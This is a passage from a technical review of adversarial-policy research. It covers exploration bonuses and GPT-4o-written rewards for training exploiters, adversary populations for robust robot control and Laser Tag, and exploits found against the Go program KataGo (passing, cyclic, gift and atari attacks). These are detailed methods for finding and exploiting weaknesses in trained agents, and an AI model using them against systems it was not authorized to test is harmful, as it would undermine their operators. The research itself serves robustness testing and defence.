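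Retraining the victim worked much like a novelty reward. Once the runner could cope with the familiar exploit, a new exploiter gained almost nothing by rediscovering it and had to find something else. The tester does not need to define what counts as different behaviour, but has to train a new victim for every round and check each new exploiter against the original victim. Gleave and colleagues report one round, so it is unclear how many more weaknesses further rounds would have exposed. As Gleave told Filan, testers can never be sure that this kind of search has found every exploit.

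### Four bonuses for exploring

A tester can instead push a single exploiter to explore more widely while it trains. Zheng and colleagues do this with four alternative bonuses. Let d(s) be the share of time the game spends in state s while the exploiter plays, with later moments counting for less.

The state-coverage bonus rewards the exploiter for spreading its time over many states. It measures the spread by entropy,

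H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s), summed over all states s.

The entropy is 0.69 if the game spends equal time in two states, and 0.33 if it spends 90% of the time in one of them.

The policy-coverage bonus applies the same formula to the sum of d(s) over every version of the exploiter so far. An exploiter could keep earning the state-coverage bonus by wandering through the same large region in every game, but the policy-coverage bonus for that region shrinks as visits accumulate.

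The risk bonus rewards the exploiter for drawing the victim towards a state that the tester has chosen. It equals the negative of the average distance between the victim's state and the chosen one. Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state as the target, so in a race the exploiter gets a larger bonus for holding the victim near the start.

The divergence bonus rewards the exploiter for choosing actions unlike those of its earlier versions. Zheng and colleagues train a second network to imitate the earlier versions, and the bonus is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exploiter's action probabilities and the imitator's. This divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

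A simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so Zheng and colleagues can't get d(s) by counting visits. They estimate it as 1/r(s), where r(s) is the distance from s to its K-th nearest neighbour among recorded states. For state coverage, the recorded states come only from games by the latest version of the exploiter, and for policy coverage they come from all games so far. The reward at each step is the derivative of the entropy, −ln d(s) − 1, which is ln r(s) − 1 under this estimate. If a state's K-th nearest neighbour is ten times as far away, the reward is 2.3 higher.

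In a two-player contest, both coverage bonuses have one part that rewards new states of the exploiter's body and another that rewards new states of the victim's. In You Shall Not Pass, policy coverage gave a win rate of 83.91% at its best setting. When the victim's part had zero weight, the win rate fell to 60%, about the same as with no bonus. Going by the formula as written, rewarding the exploiter for its own new movements did not help, and the gain came from pushing the victim into unfamiliar situations.

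### Keeping the bonus from crowding out winning

The training method, PPO, judges each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Zheng and colleagues calculate one advantage for winning and another for the bonus, then add them together with a weight τ on the bonus. The weight is

τ = 1/(1 + c),

where c starts at zero. After each update, c goes up by η times any fall in the win rate and down by η times any rise, but never below zero. The tester sets η, which controls how strongly the weight reacts.

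Throughout a run, this rule keeps c equal to η times the gap between the exploiter's best win rate so far and its current one. With η = 5, the bonus gets half weight when the win rate is 20 percentage points below its best. With η = 50, this happens at two points below. Zheng and colleagues tested values of η from 1 to 50 and found that larger ones worked better.

They describe the rule as shifting emphasis from exploring to winning as training goes on, but it does this only when the win rate has dropped. An exploiter that improves steadily keeps the full bonus to the end, so the rule limits backsliding but does not guarantee that the final exploiter wins most.

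### What the bonuses found

In You Shall Not Pass, the policy-coverage bonus raised the exploiter's win rate from 59.64% to 83.91%. The blocker trained with the bonus aggressively obstructs the runner instead of lying on the ground. In Kick and Defend, the bonus raised the win rate from 47.02% to 56.96%. Gleave and colleagues had found that goalies moving at random or not at all could win 30% to 50% of games there, so the attack without the bonus may have been little better than doing nothing.

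Jiang and colleagues get similar or higher win rates by changing the main reward. In each of four rounds, the language model GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, and the researchers briefly train an exploiter on each. GPT-4o then picks the most successful candidate and uses its training record to write the next four. This raised the win rate from 51% to 80% in You Shall Not Pass, from 68% to 87% in Kick and Defend, and from 37% to 60% in Sumo Humans.

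A further stage of training raised these figures to 85%, 91% and 65%. In this stage, Jiang and colleagues identified the moments when acting randomly would hurt the victim most. At those moments, they rewarded the exploiter for causing large changes in the victim's actions through small changes in what the victim sensed.

The final Sumo reward credits the exploiter for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent. Any good wrestler does these things, so the higher win rate may come partly from better wrestling rather than a flaw specific to the victim, and is therefore weak evidence of a new weakness. The method also relies on a small population, since it trains sixteen short-lived exploiters to choose a single reward.

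Zheng and colleagues tested all four bonuses on robots that work alone. The exploiter here is a program that slightly distorts the victim's sensor readings, within a fixed limit, rather than an opponent. The table gives the victim's average reward in seven of their nine tasks with rare rewards. A success is worth about 1, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

| Victim's task | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
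|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah running | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Ant running | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid running | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

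None of the four bonuses is best on every task. The risk bonus does almost no damage to the half-cheetah but is the strongest attack on the running humanoid. Policy coverage has the lowest average of the four, 0.23 over these seven tasks, compared with 0.39 without a bonus. Choosing the strongest bonus for each task lowers the average to 0.15. Some of that extra drop may be due to chance variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as 0.23 versus 0.80.

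Relying on one attack can also rank victims in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues attacked two-legged walking robots trained with methods meant to make them resist distorted readings. Under an older attack that uses the victim's own training reward, a robot trained with WocaR scored 3,770, the highest of any, while one trained with RADIAL scored 3,320. Adding the risk bonus to the attack cut WocaR's score to 2,740, but no bonus cut RADIAL's below 4,300. When each robot is judged by its lowest score under any attack, RADIAL ranks well above WocaR. The bonus accounts for only a little of this change, because the attack without a bonus, using a simpler reward based on walking speed, had already cut WocaR's score to 2,871.

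### Whether a bonus can replace a population

A good exploration bonus seems to raise the lower bound about as much as running several seeds does. In You Shall Not Pass, policy coverage reached 84% and rewards written by a language model reached 85%, both far above what the same researchers got from the plain attack. Neither is above the 86% that Gleave and colleagues got from the best of five plain runs, and the three figures are too close to rank. The large increase in the bound came from that first attack in 2019.

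The tripping exploiter clearly exposed a new weakness, because it beat a runner that had learned to resist confusion. The obstructing blocker from Zheng and colleagues probably did too, since it doesn't win by lying in odd positions, though it may depend on the same poor handling of contact as the tripping exploiter. Hiding each blocker from the original runner would be an easy way to check whether either relies on confusion.

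A bonus is a poorer substitute for a population when the aim is to find many different exploits. The policy-coverage bonus pushes an exploiter away from what it did earlier in training, but the run ends with one policy, and any exploit it abandoned is lost unless the tester saved that version. The tester also can't tell beforehand which bonus will work best against a given victim, and Zheng and colleagues advise trying all four. One run with each bonus and one without would produce five exploiters that differ in objective as well as seed, the same number that Gleave and colleagues trained for each victim.

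## Robot control and Laser Tag: how many adversaries to train

Gleave and colleagues' results don't show whether five exploiters per victim are enough. Most of the evidence on how many to train comes from attempts to make an agent more robust by training it against several opponents. The agent keeps learning during this training, so its opponents are not exploiters in the strict sense, and researchers call them adversaries.

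In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to run while an adversary disturbed their movements. At each step, the robot and the adversary each choose an action, and the simulator carries out the sum. The adversary's action can be at most a quarter as large as the robot's, and its reward is the negative of the robot's.

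The robot and its adversaries all start from random weights. Before each game, the program picks one adversary uniformly at random to play the whole game. After 100,000 steps of play, PPO updates the robot on all the games and each adversary on the games it played. This cycle repeats 700 times. Training doesn't reward the adversaries for differing from one another, so their differences come only from their initial weights and the chance events of their games.

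Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the need for several adversaries with the example of a robot learning to walk east in a wind from the north or south. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push against that wind and may become unstable when it stops. An adversary that changes direction at random from step to step is little better, because its gusts cancel out on average. With several adversaries, the robot can face a steady north wind in one game and a steady south wind in the next, so it must learn to handle both.

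Vinitsky and colleagues predict that the adversaries will end up alike if the robot has only one weakness, and will spread out if it has several. Once the robot has adapted too closely to one adversary, another can gain by attacking a different weakness. But the reward doesn't guarantee that they will spread out, because each adversary earns most by attacking the robot's worst weakness, whatever the others do. They may all attack it until the robot repairs it. Vinitsky and colleagues don't measure how different their adversaries became.

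### Swapping adversaries between seeds

A robot may do well in training only because it has learned to handle the particular adversary it trained against. To check this, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds, then tested each robot against the adversaries from every seed. Robots trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from other seeds. Robots trained with three adversaries generally performed well against all of them.

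When robots had trained with a single adversary, adversaries from other robots' training did far more damage than the robot's own. Someone testing a finished agent may therefore get a higher lower bound on its exploitability by borrowing adversaries trained against other agents, which only requires playing the games.

The result for three adversaries is less certain. Each score is an average over the three adversaries from a seed, so two weak adversaries could hide a strong one. Vinitsky and colleagues concede that adversaries may be weaker when they train in threes, though they point to the robots' better results in other tests. A new exploiter trained against the finished robot might also do much better than any of these adversaries, each of which had trained only against the robot from its own seed.

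*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used an earlier version of the swap test on Laser Tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. When matched with partners from other seeds, pairs of agents that had trained together lost 34% of their combined reward on the smallest of three maps and 72% on the largest. Training agents in levels, each against a mixture of agents from levels up to its own, cut the loss on the largest map to 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten, so there was almost nothing to gain beyond five.

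### Three adversaries or twenty-five

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested each robot under physical conditions not used in training. The eight tests used different combinations of high and low friction for the floor and parts of the robot's body. The table shows the average reward over the eight tests and ten training seeds.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
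| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

For the hopper, a one-legged robot, three adversaries gave a score 75% higher than one, and five did no better than three. The half-cheetah did best with five, while the number of adversaries made little difference for the ant.

The hopper's average combines very different results from the eight tests. In five of them, training with three adversaries instead of one nearly doubled the reward, from about 1,170 to 2,190. In the other three, the reward rose only from about 500 to 600, and a hopper trained with no adversary scored about 560. A hopper trained with randomly varied friction and mass scored about 1,680 in those three tests, so higher rewards were possible. The adversaries had evidently prepared the robot for some kinds of trouble but left it almost unprepared for others, and using five adversaries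 didn't help.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the hopper against up to eleven adversaries, the most their machines could hold in memory. The test score rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They kept the total training fixed at about 70 million steps, so each adversary got about 23 million steps with three adversaries and about 6 million with eleven. They had expected diminishing returns because the robot would spend much of its time learning to beat half-trained opponents, but they say the experiment doesn't prove that this caused the decline.

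The best number of adversaries was much higher in a driving experiment. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained a car to follow another at a safe distance while adversaries drove the car in front. They then froze the follower, trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each, and counted the collisions during that training. The original follower averaged 800 collisions. Training it against one adversary raised the average to 1,150, but it fell to 456 with five adversaries, 224 with ten and 78 with twenty-five. With fifty, it rose to 320.

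Kuutti and colleagues also kept total training fixed, at 2,500 episodes, and suggest that with fifty adversaries, each got too little experience. With twenty-five, each still had only about 100 episodes, which may have been enough because the adversaries had already trained against the original follower.

### A full training allowance for every opponent

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained every opponent for 25 million steps, as many as the agent it trained against, rather than splitting the training budget. Training with 80 opponents therefore took about 2 billion steps in total, 81 times the agent's own 25 million.

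Czempin and Gleave's main test used a version of Laser Tag in which a hit gives one player a point and takes one from the other. The players have identical roles, so if an exploiter gains points on average, its victim is exploitable. They trained five victims by self-play and five for each population size, then attacked each victim with three new exploiters from different seeds.

On average, exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps to start beating the self-play victims and almost twice as many to start beating victims trained with 80 opponents. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 generally followed the same trend, though the results were noisy and the benefit of adding opponents shrank as the population grew.

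The comparison changed when Czempin and Gleave continued training the exploiters to 50 million steps. Average winnings against the self-play victims began to fall after about 20 million steps, while exploiters of the other victims came to win on average, so by the end the self-play victims looked harder to exploit. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the decline reflects unstable training of the exploiters. It doesn't lower the bound on how much the victim can lose, because a tester can keep an earlier version of an exploiter that later gets worse.

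The results also varied widely between runs, and some self-play victims were hard to exploit at all. With only three attacks per victim, it is difficult to tell whether such a victim is robust or the attacks failed by chance. If each attack had a 30% chance of success, all three would fail about a third of the time. Czempin and Gleave also report averages over all attacks rather than the best result against each victim.

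Czempin and Gleave found a different pattern in Simple Push, a game with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching. The exploiters succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players to send each other symbols, which had no effect on the game. An exploiter playing the defender then earned almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the aggressor's usual opponent did.

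Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this advantage, and using 4, 8 or 16 instead made no discernible difference. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows many more variations. They suggest that a lack of variety could also explain why Vinitsky and colleagues gained so little from larger populations, since an adversary that can only make small changes to a robot's actions has fewer ways to attack.

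### Why several adversaries might help

Vinitsky and colleagues raise three possible reasons for the gains, but say they have no compelling theoretical account of why their method works. Several adversaries may find more weaknesses than a single adversary would, or training several may make it more likely that at least one becomes strong. Drawing an adversary at random may also come closer to a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among policies.

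None of these reasons would matter if training were perfect. Let r(v, e) be the average reward of robot v against adversary e. With n adversaries drawn equally often, the robot's overall reward is the average of r(v, e₁), …, r(v, eₙ). Each adversary affects only its own term, so

min (1/n) Σ r(v, eᵢ) = (1/n) Σ min r(v, eᵢ) = min r(v, e).

The robot would do as badly against one perfect adversary as against n. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for a robot that trains against the worst of several adversaries. They conclude that a population helps because it makes a strong adversary easier to find.

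Their argument assumes that adversaries are drawn at random, each with a probability p of being almost as damaging as the worst possible one. The chance that none of m adversaries is that damaging is then (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 10%, 29 adversaries give a 95% chance of including at least one. But a robot that faces all its adversaries equally often will seldom face the strong one, which could be another reason large populations do worse.

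Dong and colleagues trained ten adversaries but had the robot learn only from games against the three it was currently doing worst against. They then stopped training the robot and tested it by training new adversaries against it with ten different seeds. The hopper scored 0.54 (higher is better) after training against one adversary, 0.70 after training against ten drawn equally often, and 0.84 after training against the hardest three of ten. The corresponding scores for a two-legged walker were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.68.

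These results favour the explanation that strong adversaries matter most, but three adversaries can also cover more weaknesses than one. Training against only the strongest of the ten would help separate the two explanations. The benefit of drawing from all ten also depended on the training method. The scores above are for TRPO. With PPO, the hopper scored 0.88 after training against one adversary but only 0.68 after training against ten drawn equally often.

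Drawing equally from a large set of adversaries also gave no advantage in a wind-farm experiment. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for two turbines while adversaries falsified the sensor readings. Controllers trained only against the latest adversary did better than those trained against all earlier ones. The best of them produced 7.9% more power than a farm with no steering, even against the most damaging adversary in the final comparison. Quick and colleagues warn that different seeds would almost certainly give different results.

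It would be easy to test whether mixed strategies explain the gains by giving a single adversary a source of randomness to observe, as Vinitsky and colleagues suggest. In the wind example, the adversary could use a random number at the start of each game to decide whether to blow steadily from the north or the south. If one such adversary worked as well as a population, that would be good evidence for the mixed-strategy explanation.

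In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) used randomness differently. They trained one robot and one adversary, but added noise to every update so that training would explore a range of policies. This produced more robust robots than standard methods on several tasks. They attribute the improvement to more stable training and don't claim that a mixed strategy is a better goal. In their toy problems, the noise helped learners escape points where ordinary training got stuck. A population might produce a strong adversary in the same way, so their results don't settle which explanation is right.

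The contrast between Simple Push and Laser Tag is the best evidence that populations help by covering more weaknesses, since more opponents helped in Laser Tag, the game with more strategies. But Czempin and Gleave didn't count the weaknesses their opponents found, and the extra opponents may have helped only because a strong one is harder to train in Laser Tag.

### Thousands of attackers against a fixed agent

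Both Vinitsky et al. and Czempin and Gleave measured how robust an agent became after training with a population, which is only indirect evidence of how many exploiters a tester should train against a fixed agent. A weak adversary can harm an agent's training by taking up games that a stronger one could have used. Since a weak exploiter wastes only compute, the hopper's decline with more than three adversaries is no reason to stop at three exploiters.

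*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested each finished robot against 2,328 attackers that learn to distort sensor readings, compared with the 30 to 200 typical in earlier work. The attackers came from three training methods and many settings, some of them repeated with several seeds.

The best attack settings depended heavily on the victim. Andam and colleagues trained robots with six defence methods and attacked each with 432 versions of the same attack. The strongest 5% of versions against each defence had little overlap with those against the others. An attack tuned against one robot may therefore make another look more robust than it is.

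They also tested whether a smaller search would be enough. Against robots trained with a defence called PA-ATLA, they tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None produced a stronger attack than the full search of 432 settings, though the larger samples came closer.

As in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, using only one kind of attack could reverse the ranking of two defences. Against the strongest attacker of one type, a two-legged walker trained with PA-ATLA earned a reward of 4,701, while one trained with Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, earned only 2,155. Against the strongest attacker of any type, the PA-ATLA walker's reward fell to 1,624 and the Advis walker's stayed at 2,155. Rewards varied a good deal between episodes, so the gap between 1,624 and 2,155 is less certain than the PA-ATLA walker's fall from 4,701.

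Averaging over the attackers was misleading too. In a comparison of five robots, one ranked above another on both the mean and the median, even though some attackers reduced its reward to almost nothing and the other never failed so badly. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over a small share of the strongest attackers. Their large population of attackers gives a much better lower bound on how much each robot can lose, but they didn't examine how many distinct weaknesses the attackers had found. Testing all six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each type of robot.

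## Go: attacks on KataGo from different starting points

Two research teams with several members in common have attacked the Go program KataGo with exploiters that started from different networks. The weakness an exploiter found depended partly on its starting network. Different weaknesses are easier to tell apart in Go than with robot attackers, because an expert can see from the game record how the exploiter won, whereas one robot's fall looks much like another.

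### How Go and KataGo's search work

In Go, two players, black and white, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid or passing. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Players score points for the area of the board they hold, white gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

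KataGo learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, KataGo also builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To add a position, it walks down the tree from the current one, and at each of its own turns takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

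V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions already examined after c, and p(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. N is the number of positions in the tree from this point down, n(c) is the number of those that follow c, and α is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high p(c) but that the search has seldom tried. KataGo chooses the opponent's moves in the tree in the same way.

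Each walk down the tree is called a visit. With one visit, KataGo plays directly from its network without looking ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They estimate that with one visit it was about as good as a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it was better than any human. More visits also make a victim harder to exploit, so a win rate against KataGo means little without the number of visits.

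### The passing and cyclic exploits

Wang and colleagues trained their exploiters much as KataGo was trained, with two main changes. First, the exploiter played against the frozen victim and learned only from its own moves. Second, when the exploiter's search reached one of the victim's turns, it took the reply from the victim's network instead of its own. This requires running the victim's network but not seeing its weights. It also models the victim as a player that doesn't search, so the modeled victim is weaker than the real one.

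An exploiter with random weights would lose every game to a strong KataGo, so it first trained against early versions of the program. Once it won half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it reached the latest version, it faced that version with more search visits in stages.

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games when the victim played without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the rest of the board, which the victim controlled. The victim then passed, and the exploiter ended the game by passing too. Under the rules KataGo was set to use, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it, so the small corner was enough to win. Human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones as dead. Training this exploiter took about 20 Nvidia V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

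Wang and colleagues repaired the victim by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The passing exploiter then lost all of its 1,000 games. They trained a new exploiter from random weights against the repaired victim, and this exploiter learned what they call the cyclic exploit. It places a small group, lets the victim surround that group with a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. The victim could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but its network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring.

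The cyclic exploiter won all of its 1,048 games against the repaired victim when the victim played without search, and 95.7% when the victim used 4,096 visits. It won 97.3% of games against the original victim at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. It still loses to amateurs, who don't make the mistakes it depends on.

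As with the runner that Gleave and colleagues repaired, after one weakness was fixed, the next exploiter found another that the original victim already had. The passing exploit took less than 1% as much training to find as the cyclic one, so several seeds run against the unrepaired victim might well have all settled on passing. The second weakness hardly changed the lower bound for the victim without search, because the first exploiter already won almost every game. It changed the bound much more when the victim used search, since the passing exploiter won only 15% of games against the original victim at 8 visits, or 88% when it used a search that simulated the victim's own and took much more compute.

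Wang and colleagues also started an exploiter from an early KataGo network and trained it against the repaired victim. It found a third exploit, based on a standoff called a seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the repair prevented this, so the victim played and lost. The same exploiter lost to the original victim, which could pass, so the repair had created the weakness. Only a test against the original victim could show this. The result also shows fairly directly that the starting point matters, because two exploiters with different starting networks found different weaknesses in the same victim.

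### The gift exploit

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with cyclic groups, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original cyclic exploiter almost always lost. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the newer networks, and it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same exploit.

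In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024. They started two exploiters from the retrained cyclic exploiter. To encourage exploration, they started a third from a much earlier checkpoint (saved copy) of the original exploiter, when it had just learned to beat KataGo at one visit and didn't yet use the cyclic exploit.

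The exploiter from the early checkpoint found a new weakness in the December network. It induces the victim to play a stone that lets the exploiter capture two of the victim's stones. The victim would normally capture one stone back, but here a rule called superko forbids that because it would recreate an earlier position. One of the exploiter's dead groups then comes back to life. This "gift" exploit won 91% of games at 512 visits.

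In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, where superko rarely matters and the gift is harmless. The network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, so the developer's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

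The loss follows so quickly that a modest amount of search can detect it in advance, and the gift exploiter's win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits. A cyclic group can be doomed long before its capture, so extra search protects less against cyclic attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both teams, tried to copy the exploits by hand against the December network. The gift exploit worked at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. A cyclic exploit with a large inner group worked at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

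The two exploiters that started from the cyclic exploiter found more variants of the cyclic attack. One trained against the December network and won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The other trained against the May 2024 network and won 75% and 56% against it at the same visit counts. This second exploiter also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the exploiter trained for that network. Using an exploiter trained against a different target also helped with the running robots.

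The gift exploit therefore added to coverage but didn't have the highest win rate against a victim that searches deeply. Win rates of 27% and 35% also don't raise the lower bound on exploitability. That bound is already 50%, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against the victim, taking both colours together. These win rates are still good evidence of a weakness, because the victim loses by making mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

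The gift exploiter won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, although KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge positions this exploiter creates. The exploiter had probably learned to steer one particular network into such positions and couldn't do the same with others. A victim may therefore have a weakness even if the transfer matrix, the table of every exploiter's results against every victim, shows a zero, because the exploiter may have failed to create the positions that expose that weakness.

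Tseng and colleagues did not set out to compare starting points, and the comparison has gaps. They trained only one exploiter from the early checkpoint against the December network, so a second seed might have found a different weakness. The exploiters also differed in how much they were trained and how quickly their victims got stronger. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of these exploiters to its training, the gift exploiter won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked that network only from the cyclic starting point, so it is unclear whether an exploiter from the early checkpoint would have found another weakness.

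An exploiter that began as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps, though other exploiters had clearly improved by then. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the strongest exploiter that Bakhtin and colleagues trained had started from the victim's networks. Perhaps a copy of KataGo plays sound moves too consistently to find a strange strategy that wins, but Tseng and colleagues can't rule out that it would have improved with more training.

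### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to remove the cyclic weakness by alternately training a victim and an exploiter. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic exploiter. In each round, the victim first trained to resist the latest exploiter, playing it in 18% of games and itself in the rest. The exploiter then trained further against the new victim, which stayed frozen. Victims and exploiters are numbered from 1 to 9 by the round that produced them.

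Each exploiter started against a victim with little search (or, in the first four rounds, a partly trained victim) and faced a victim using more visits once it was winning often enough. The table's last column shows the most visits the finished victim used during the exploiter's training.

| Round | GPU-days for victim | GPU-days for exploiter | Most visits reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
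| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each victim soon learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the exploiter it was training against. Tseng and colleagues then played every exploiter against every victim at several levels of search. With at least 16 visits, a victim generally beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds. An exploiter that could beat its own victim could also beat all the earlier victims.

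Victims kept their resistance because their training data still included games from all the previous rounds. The exploiters' data didn't, so their success against older victims suggests that the newer exploits had worked on those victims from the beginning.

This pattern limits the value of the nine exploiters as a population. The first eight add almost nothing to the lower bound for victim 9, because victim 9 has learned to beat them. Exploiter 9 works against every victim. The earlier exploiters are useful mainly as a record of variants that once worked, all of which are cyclic.

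### Victims that looked robust because their exploiters were stuck

Exploiters 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, even when those victims used as few as 16 visits. A tester who tested each exploiter only against its own victim would have concluded that victims 5, 6 and 8 were robust, and might have stopped after the fifth round.

This conclusion would have been wrong, because exploiter 9 beat victims 5, 6 and 8 as well as its own, including at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier exploiters had probably got stuck in local optima, refining the first attack that had some success.

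The later victims may still have been harder to attack, in that finding a successful exploit took more training. Two of the weak exploiters, 6 and 8, may also have stopped training too soon. Each received around 300 GPU-days, compared with 1,005 for exploiter 9. That explanation fits exploiter 5 less well, since it received 862 GPU-days.

The practical lesson for testers is to play each new exploiter against all the earlier victims. Exploiters that get stuck also waste the defender's effort. Victims 6, 7 and 9 each trained against an exploiter that had barely worked on the previous victim, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that these victims could learn much from it.

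Exploiter 9 won 59% of games against victim 9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Surprisingly, the original 2022 KataGo network did better, winning 66% when both used 4,096 visits. As in Sumo Humans, the best lower bound came from an ordinary opponent. The nine rounds had made the victim slightly worse at ordinary Go, and this lost it more games against a good player than the cyclic weakness did against exploiter 9.

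### Two attackers from outside the nine rounds

A real-world attacker might have access only to the finished victim, not the earlier versions used in training exploiter 9. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more exploiters directly against victim 9.

The first started from the same early checkpoint as the gift exploiter and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It won 81% of games against victim 9 at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues call it the atari exploiter because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the victim could capture them on its next move. It gets the victim to build a large ring held together by pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally strong connections. It then threatens to cut one of these connections. The victim should capture some of the stones in atari, but it defends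 the connection instead and loses the whole ring.

The second attack started from the original cyclic exploiter and produced another cyclic variant, which begins with several passes. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues had expected this attack to be stronger because it started from an exploiter that had already beaten a victim with deep search.

Exploiter 9's 59% shows that victim 9 was not safe at 4,096 visits. The other two tests alone would have made it look easy to exploit at 512 visits but almost safe at 4,096. Both attackers, despite their different starting points, had missed an exploit that worked, so agreement between exploiters is weak evidence that no better exploit exists.

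It isn't clear why some exploits still work against deep search and others don't. Exploiter 9, the atari exploiter and the exploiter that begins by passing all trained against victims with at most 512 visits, but exploiter 9 had much more training than the others. The starting point may matter too, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the exploiter that won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits had a similar kind of start and training schedule to the exploiter that begins by passing, which failed at 4,096 visits.

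More training might have helped both attackers. Their progress had levelled off, but the original cyclic exploiter also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search. A plateau therefore doesn't reliably show that a run is finished, which makes it hard to choose between continuing and restarting.

### Why most of the exploits were cyclic

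Almost all the successful exploits that Tseng and colleagues found were cyclic. This could reflect a weakness of KataGo or the way they trained their exploiters, and there is evidence for both.

KataGo plays cyclic positions badly. In his comment, its developer points out that these positions are rare in self-play but vary enormously. For example, the ring can be large or small, and the group inside it can be safe, dead or undecided. What KataGo has learned from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough to these positions, which leaves many separate flaws. The developer expects any single exploiter to find one or two of them, more or less by accident, and then stop searching because it isn't rewarded for finding more.

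Other Go programs share the weakness. Humans have used cyclic attacks to beat several of them, and the original exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. One suspected cause was the convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that such a network might judge groups by passing along counts of liberties, a shortcut that works in more than 99.9% of cases. The commenter gave a probability of over 70% to the broader idea that convolution and a shortage of cyclic examples together caused the weakness.

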